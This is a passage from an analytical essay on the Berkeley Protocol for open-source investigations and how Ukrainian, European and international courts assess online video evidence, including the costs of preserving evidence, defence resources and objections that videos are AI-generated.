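The July 2025 case concerned a person accused of serving as a dean at a university that the occupation authorities ran in Mariupol's name. Defence lawyers complained that nobody had established who owned the Telegram channels or who checked what they published. The judges answered that the inspections had followed article 237 and that the defence had neither refuted the information nor asked for an expert. The judges also had other evidence, because witnesses had recognised the accused in the photographs and video.

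Hloviuk objects that the defence has no duty to disprove the prosecution's evidence. She also argues that the complaint was about reliability, although the lawyers had framed it as one about admissibility. She is right that a correctly completed inspection record shows only what was on the channel that day, not whether the posts were true. Hloviuk wants investigators and judges to use the Protocol's advice on checking the source, the file and the content, so that an outsider can see why a court believed an item. Her recommendation suggests that courts don't yet do this consistently.

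Supreme Court judges discussed the same problem at an event in June 2022, described in the Ukrainian Judiciary's *SC Judges and Experts Discussed the Admissibility of Electronic Evidence* (2022). Oleksandra Yanovska wanted a single procedure for recording and storing online data, known to all police and judges. Arkadii Bushchenko thought the problem was reliability, not admissibility. He warned against putting methods into law because technology would make them outdated and judges might trust an item merely because its paperwork was correct. His warning also applies to a court that treats the Protocol as a checklist.

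Four years later, two judges of the Supreme Court's Grand Chamber reviewed the case law at another round table. The Ukrainian Judiciary's *Supreme Court Grand Chamber judges analyze case law* (2026) reports that Lev Kyshakevych said courts consistently apply the Code's general rules. Investigators do not need a judge's permission to inspect public pages, and courts do not automatically exclude screenshots or copies on a DVD. Nadiia Stefaniv said that courts apply the Protocol "not as a direct source of law, but as an authoritative recommendation". She added that trial judges increasingly give web addresses in their rulings, follow the verification process and answer the defence's objections in detail.

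Stefaniv's statement suggests that Ukrainian courts use the Protocol more often than one Supreme Court ruling indicates. But she was speaking at an event, and the Court's account of it does not identify the rulings she had in mind. Hloviuk, however, citing earlier research by Pashkovskyi, reports that verdicts usually refer to an inspection record without recording whether anyone verified the material. Practice may have improved since that research, or Stefaniv may have been thinking of the better judgments.

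The Ukrainian Bar Association's trial monitors also found courts mentioning OSINT more often. *Monitoring of Court Proceedings and Analysis of Court Decisions* (Salenko, Zahynei-Zabolotenko and colleagues, 2026) singles out an Odesa verdict of 6 January 2026 for its clear treatment of the evidence. The accused had taken part in detentions and torture during the occupation of Kherson. The court saw no reason to doubt the online information about him because the victim had confirmed it at the hearing. The monitors' account of the verdict does not mention the Protocol.

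Defence lawyers have also had few chances to test such evidence with their client present. The monitors report that courts tried most war crimes cases without the defendant there. In the verdicts they analysed, the defendant was present in only three cases and admitted guilt in all three. The monitors could not tell from the other verdicts how active the defence lawyers had been.

### The European Court of Human Rights

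The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against states and has no detailed rules on the admissibility of evidence. It leaves those to national law and asks whether the proceedings as a whole were fair. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, Russia objected to a photograph that existed in two versions. The judges accepted an explanation for the two versions and, in their 2022 decision, dismissed Russia's remaining objections because it had pointed only to "potential" fakery, which fell well short of showing that anyone had fabricated the picture. The ICC judges expressed much the same view of deepfakes in interviews, and neither court needed the Protocol to reach it.

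The European Court of Human Rights has long cared about how investigators handle evidence. The barrister Jeremy McBride gives several examples in a paper for the Council of Europe, apparently from 2022. In *Horvatić v. Croatia* (2013), nobody had recorded how the police took and packed forensic samples, or whether they had changed gloves between items. The trial court ignored the defence's objections, and the European Court found the trial unfair. A missing custody log for a video could raise a similar problem.

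In *The Applicable International Legal Framework and Standards Concerning Open-Source and Electronic Evidence*, McBride noted that the court had not yet had to consider the Protocol. He expected prosecutors to find it easier to satisfy the court that a trial was fair if they could show they had followed the Protocol. This is plausible, but it is a prediction.

### Mock hearings

Lawyers have also staged hearings to see how a judge might respond to online evidence. In the best documented one, GLAN and Bellingcat worked with a Swansea University academic to simulate a challenge in an English court, which they used to improve their manual. In February 2021, Joanna Korner, then an English judge and now a judge at the ICC, heard arguments about a real video of an air strike on Sana'a, Yemen, in May 2018. The organisers invented a Saudi pilot as the defendant, his admission that he had carried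 out the strike, and a doctor who had treated the wounded.

The defence could challenge the video on several grounds. Nobody knew who had filmed it, somebody had edited it, and Twitter had stripped out its metadata. The man who uploaded it was biased against the Saudi-led coalition. Korner nevertheless admitted it, relying on an open source analyst's findings, other posts about the attack, the doctor's evidence, the short time available for making a sophisticated fake, the damage visible in the video and the pilot's admission. She excluded the speech in it because the risk of prejudice outweighed its value as proof.

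Korner mentioned the Protocol twice and said it set out the methodology for proper open source investigations. She accepted the analyst as an expert although he had no technical knowledge of metadata. Minogue and colleagues think the Protocol's existence helped persuade her that open source investigation was a legitimate field of expertise. If so, the Protocol could help someone qualify as an expert witness even when nobody has followed it step by step.

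But the exercise can't show that compliance with the Protocol gets a video admitted. GLAN and Bellingcat had developed their method before the Protocol came out, and Korner did not rule on whether they had complied with it. The organisers left out chain of custody because the hearing was to last only two hours. They had also made up some of the evidence that supported the video, and a real prosecutor might not have evidence from a doctor or an admission to support it.

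In an exercise in Nairobi on 8 March 2024, Judge Diana Kavedza Mochache admitted all the contested evidence against a lieutenant from a fictional country without mentioning the Protocol. The defence had objected to a photograph, a satellite image, two videos and two reports. Kavedza applied Kenya's Evidence Act and ICC case law, and admitted one anonymous video because witnesses had described the same flight of refugees. Wayamo, a foundation that works on international criminal justice, published the ruling.

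Kavedza was fairly easy to satisfy about dates. The ruling dates the photograph to 16 June 2023, then treats metadata from 15 June as confirmation. It also states that somebody shared the satellite image in January 2023, five months before the massacre it was supposed to help prove. These may be errors in the script or the typing, but Kavedza did not comment on them. An investigator following the Protocol's advice on verification should have noticed both, as should a defence lawyer in a real trial.

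## Is the Protocol practical, and does it cover enough?

The Protocol suits an organisation that can afford storage and has someone to turn its general advice into a manual. A small group with neither will find parts of it hard to follow. It also leaves out much of the digital evidence used at trial, such as data from seized phones, and it dates from before generative AI became an everyday problem.

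### General advice or instructions?

GLAN and Bellingcat regard the Protocol as high-level guidance, and their manual supplies steps that it lacks. For example, OHCHR tells investigators to compute a hash value when they collect a file, using whichever method is currently accepted. The passage doesn't name a method or a program, and refers them to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for the accepted method. A new volunteer may pick an obsolete method or give up, though an experienced investigator will settle the question quickly.

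Wright and Ysart (2026), in *From Guidance to Proof*, disagree and call the text an operational protocol, "not merely a statement of principles". They are right about the chapter on collection, which lists eight kinds of information to save with a post. It also recommends synchronising the computer's clock with a time server, as do the ICC prosecutor's guidelines for NGOs. Ana could work through that list without a manual. She would have more trouble with the section on tools, which sets out the drawbacks of commercial, custom-built and free software and leaves the choice to her.

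The drafters named no specific tools because tools change. White (2023), in *Closing cases with open-source*, notes that social media platforms generally don't let users download videos directly, so investigators depend on outside websites and programs. These can stop working when a platform changes its site. A list of recommended tools from 2020 would probably have been out of date before the official translations appeared.

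The drafters were therefore right to keep tools out of a UN publication, but somebody else has to write the instructions and keep them current. Practitioners told White that some investigative bodies have no standard operating procedures even for their own staff, who store material however they choose. The criticism holds for those groups, though they can start from GLAN and Bellingcat's manual.

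### The cost of keeping records

Small groups also have far more footage than they can process. White points out that there are more hours of video of the Syrian conflict than hours of the conflict itself. If Ana takes ten minutes to make a complete record of each video, she will spend 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, on 3,000 videos before she verifies any of them.

Storage costs money too. OHCHR relays IT experts' advice to keep at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. White found that only the richest groups build their own encrypted archives. Others save files on their own computers or re-upload them to personal YouTube or Vimeo accounts, where the platform could remove them a second time. Some can't afford to preserve anything themselves and rely on posts staying online.

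One reply is that investigators can scale the work to its purpose. OHCHR asks for records only "to the extent possible and reasonable" and considers it unduly burdensome to log every search result. A screenshot or a PDF may be enough for an internal note. For material that might go to court, the minimum is the web address, the source code and a capture of the full page, and everything else on the list is best practice.

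But investigators can't always predict what their material will be used for, as an example in the Protocol shows. A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar used open source material in its reports. The mission also had to hand its information to the UN mechanism that prepares criminal cases, and The Gambia relied on the mission's reports when it accused Myanmar of genocide at the International Court of Justice. An investigator who had kept only screenshots for a report could not have retrieved the source code of a post that had since been deleted.

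Scaling therefore makes more sense for verification than for collection. Ana should save the file, the three minimum items and a hash value for every video she keeps, since software can do most of this automatically. Verification is slow, so she can limit it to the few videos she relies on. She can also keep fewer videos, in line with the principle of data minimisation, although OHCHR admits that relevance is hard to judge early in an investigation. She would still have to pay for the second and third copies of the videos she keeps.

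### Certification

No independent body certifies that an organisation follows the Protocol, so a donor or prosecutor cannot ask one to confirm an NGO's claim that it complies. Wright and Ysart, whose group sells investigation services, point out that the text includes no complete system for certifying practitioners, auditing organisations or accrediting assessors.

Certifying NGOs would help a prosecutor decide which of fifty to work with. It would be less useful at trial, where the argument is about one video, because a certified NGO may still have lost that video's custody log. Audits also cost money, so groups that already struggle to pay for storage might lose credibility only because they couldn't afford a certificate.

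### Evidence outside the Protocol's scope

If the police seize the phone that filmed the smoke over Velna, it may hold the original file with its metadata, which would be better evidence than the copy Ana took from Telegram. The Protocol doesn't cover searching the phone. It also doesn't cover footage that a witness sends privately through an evidence app such as eyeWitness to Atrocities, an initiative of the International Bar Association. The app records the time and GPS coordinates and sends a master copy to a secure server.

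This limit is sensible because the power to seize a phone depends on national law, and NGOs don't have it. Much of the advice on preservation works for any digital file, whatever its source. Evidence apps are unlikely to make the Protocol redundant because, as White notes, most people will keep filming with the apps they already know.

Leiden University's *Guidelines on the Use of Digitally Derived Evidence* (2022) cover some of the missing material. They are for lawyers submitting digital evidence to international courts, and they summarise earlier rulings on videos, photographs, aerial and satellite images, intercepted communications, call records and audio recordings. *Defending in the age of open source digital user-generated evidence*, by Karnavas and Al-Malt, reproduces the Guidelines' practice points on video. Under these points, lawyers should submit whole videos, not excerpts, and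 if a witness appears in a video, they should introduce it while questioning that witness. They must also obtain the consent of witnesses and others who appear, which would be very difficult for a crowd filmed by a stranger.

The Leiden Guidelines, however, give no specific guidance on social media posts, because no ICC chamber had discussed what such posts need to be admissible. A prosecutor could apply the points on video to the Velna clip, but would find little on how to prove who ran the Telegram channel.

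The International Nuremberg Principles Academy's E-Procedure project also covers more than public material. Its 2024 final report deals with digital evidence from collection to fair trial rights, according to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026). For call records, the report lists signs of authenticity that international courts have relied on, such as the phone company's markings and a match with the known timeline. Ana's video can't link the air force commander to the attack, so a prosecutor might need call records to do so.

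Investigators may need more specialised guidance even for public posts. In December 2025 the Human Rights Center and the Institute for International Criminal Investigations (IICI) published a companion to the Murad Code, a code of conduct for handling information about sexual violence in conflict. IICI's *Release of the Open-Source Practitioner's Guide to the Murad Code* (2025) explains that investigators may come across such material without searching for it. They then have to consider the survivor's consent and safety, and the law on images of child abuse. The Protocol warns that online searches tend to miss sexual violence against men and rape within marriage, but this advice is more about finding cases than handling the footage.

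### Guidance for judges

The Protocol is mainly for investigators, although OHCHR also hoped that judges would use it to understand and evaluate investigators' methods. Judges could use more help. In *Fact-Finding Without Rules*, Gillett (2023) argues that ICC judges reach inconsistent views on whether online material is genuine, and even on which standards to apply, because they have no specific rules for it. He accepts that flexibility is useful for a court that deals with many countries and legal traditions. But it may lead to unequal treatment of defendants in different cases.

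*Evaluating digital open source imagery* (McDermott Rees, Murray and colleagues, 2024) is a guide for judges and other fact-finders that explains common techniques such as metadata analysis. McDermott Rees also worked on the interviews with ICC judges, and her co-authors include Koenig and Freeman, two of the Protocol's three coordinators. *Can't believe your eyes*, an article in Counsel by some of the guide's co-authors, warns that judges may rely on manipulated footage without knowing it, or dismiss real footage as potentially fake. It also warns that lawyers may omit important images out of caution.

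A judge who has never seen a geolocation could use the guide to understand Ana's and think of questions to ask her. But judges are free to ignore both the guide and the Protocol, so the guide won't necessarily make their decisions more consistent.

### Resources for the defence

Equality of arms requires that the defence and the prosecution have comparable means to present and test evidence. Al-Malt and Michael Karnavas, who defends people before international courts, doubt that this holds for digital evidence. The ICC prosecutor has a Cyber Unit with its own forensic experts. Defence lawyers need an expert to challenge the unit's work, but a well-qualified one is expensive. Almost all ICC defendants are too poor to pay and depend on the court's support.

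Anonymous uploaders are a further problem because the defence can't cross-examine someone nobody can identify. Karnavas and Al-Malt quote a 2013 decision in the case against Laurent Gbagbo, in which ICC judges said that without information about an anonymous source it was "all but impossible" to decide how much its account proved. It is also hard to tell whether two anonymous accounts are independent.

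Karnavas and Al-Malt don't blame the Protocol for any of this. They call it and the Leiden Guidelines excellent, and advise lawyers to consult both when offering or opposing evidence. A defence lawyer could go through Ana's collection form and ask why a box is empty, which would take only time. She would need an analyst, which a guide can't provide, to find out whether somebody had altered the smoke.

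White's more ambitious solution is a standing investigative mechanism, a permanent international body that would collect and store evidence from many conflicts. The UN would not have to recruit staff and build systems from scratch after each atrocity. Small groups could store their files with the body, and it could negotiate with social media platforms on behalf of all of them. Defence lawyers could search the whole archive and its metadata, at a lower cost to everyone. With such an archive, people in Ukraine might not have had to choose between four portals.

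Karnavas and Al-Malt, two lawyers, were sceptical of a similar plan by the International Commission of Jurists, an NGO. At a panel discussion they attended, the plan's supporters did not argue that the lack of a permanent body was making the existing UN mechanisms for Syria and Myanmar perform badly. They think the real problem is the quality of the evidence. White acknowledges other obstacles. States would have to agree to create the mechanism and decide which conflicts it covered, and it would probably depend on voluntary contributions.

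The proposal is strongest on storage, where sharing would clearly save money. It would do less for equality of arms, because access to the same files doesn't give the defence comparable means if only the prosecution can pay someone to analyse them.

### AI-made videos and false claims of fakery

Suppose somebody made the Velna video with AI at 17:50 and posted it at 18:20. The hash value and the custody log start with Ana's download at 19:05, so both could be correct even if the video was already fake when she found it.

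The Protocol's use of the word "authenticity" could mislead readers. In the section on preservation, an item has authenticity if nobody has changed it since collection, or if the archive has documented every change. A footnote explains that the word has a different meaning in law. A reader who misses it might think that a matching hash is enough to establish authenticity in the legal sense.

Ana has a better chance of spotting a fake during verification, but she could still miss it. A forger with photographs of the town could copy the skyline so that both towers line up. If a real attack took place that day, the satellite pictures would show a real hole in the roof, and Ana would have confirmed the attack but not the video. Independent footage from another phone would help more, as would speaking to the person who filmed the video. The drafters knew of the general danger and chose a deepfake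 satellite image for the cover of the 2020 edition.

Technical aids have limits. Some cameras and programs attach a signed record of how a file was made and edited, but a valid record doesn't prove that the event happened as shown. Most footage from war zones has no such record, and Dashti argues that judges should normally draw no conclusion from its absence. AI detectors can wrongly flag real videos as fake if a platform has compressed them, and can miss fakes made with a new generator.

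The opposite danger is that a defendant dismisses a real video as AI-made. Dashti calls this kind of objection "synthetic doubt" and proposes that ICC judges handle it in three stages.

| Stage | Who acts | What happens with the Velna video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline showing | the party offering the item | The prosecutor explains where Ana found the video and how she saved and verified it, and discloses any AI label or known AI editing. |
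| Specific objection | the party challenging it | The defence points to a concrete problem, such as two versions with different soundtracks. It isn't enough to say that AI can fake videos. |
| Proportionate review | the judges | They may order disclosure, hear an expert, ask for corroboration or give the video less weight. They exclude it only in exceptional cases. |

The more a case depends on the video, the more the prosecutor has to show at the first stage. No ICC chamber has yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind, so Dashti tests the scheme on hypothetical disputes over the kinds of evidence the court has seen.

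The Rome Statute forbids any reversal of the burden of proof and any "onus of rebuttal", so an obvious objection is that the second stage puts a burden on the accused. Dashti answers that the defence has to give a reason for closer scrutiny but doesn't have to prove that the video is fake. If the reason is too vague, the judges still weigh the video in the ordinary way, and the prosecutor still has to prove guilt. This answer is persuasive, and it is close to the view of one of the ICC judges whom McDermott and colleagues interviewed.

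Equality of arms is a harder requirement for the proposal to meet, though it deals well with unequal access to information. If the prosecutor holds the original download and the collection notes, Dashti wants the judges to consider ordering disclosure before they reject an objection as too vague. A poorly funded defence team could also rely on a documented alert from a detector without first proving the detector's accuracy.

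Unequal funding is a bigger problem. After disclosure, someone still has to find the flaw in the video, and Dashti concedes that the scheme can't give every defence team equal access to experts. A good fake has few visible flaws, so the defence would most need an expert when it had little to show the judges. Dashti also recommends that the court have access to neutral technical experts. They would be most useful to the defence if it could consult them before the second stage, while it is still looking for grounds for an objection.

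### The call for feedback

In November 2026, the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center and InterJust were running an online questionnaire for the Protocol's users in cooperation with OHCHR. It takes about 15 minutes, and every question is optional. The organisers ask about the Protocol's uses and shortcomings, what has changed since 2020, and where investigators who use AI most need guidance. People who gave up on the Protocol years ago are probably less likely to respond, although their answers would be especially useful.

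The question about AI concerns the investigators' own tools, which Dashti's proposal does not address. Ana might use a language model to translate the comments under the video or suggest where it was filmed. The Protocol already warns of bias in such processing, and it requires that either the user or the developer of an automated method be able to explain it in court. Ana could show the judges the model's answer and how she checked it, but she would struggle to explain how the model reached that answer.

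The organisers promise only that the answers will "inform future guidance", which could mean a new edition, a supplement on AI or something else. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have announced a revision.
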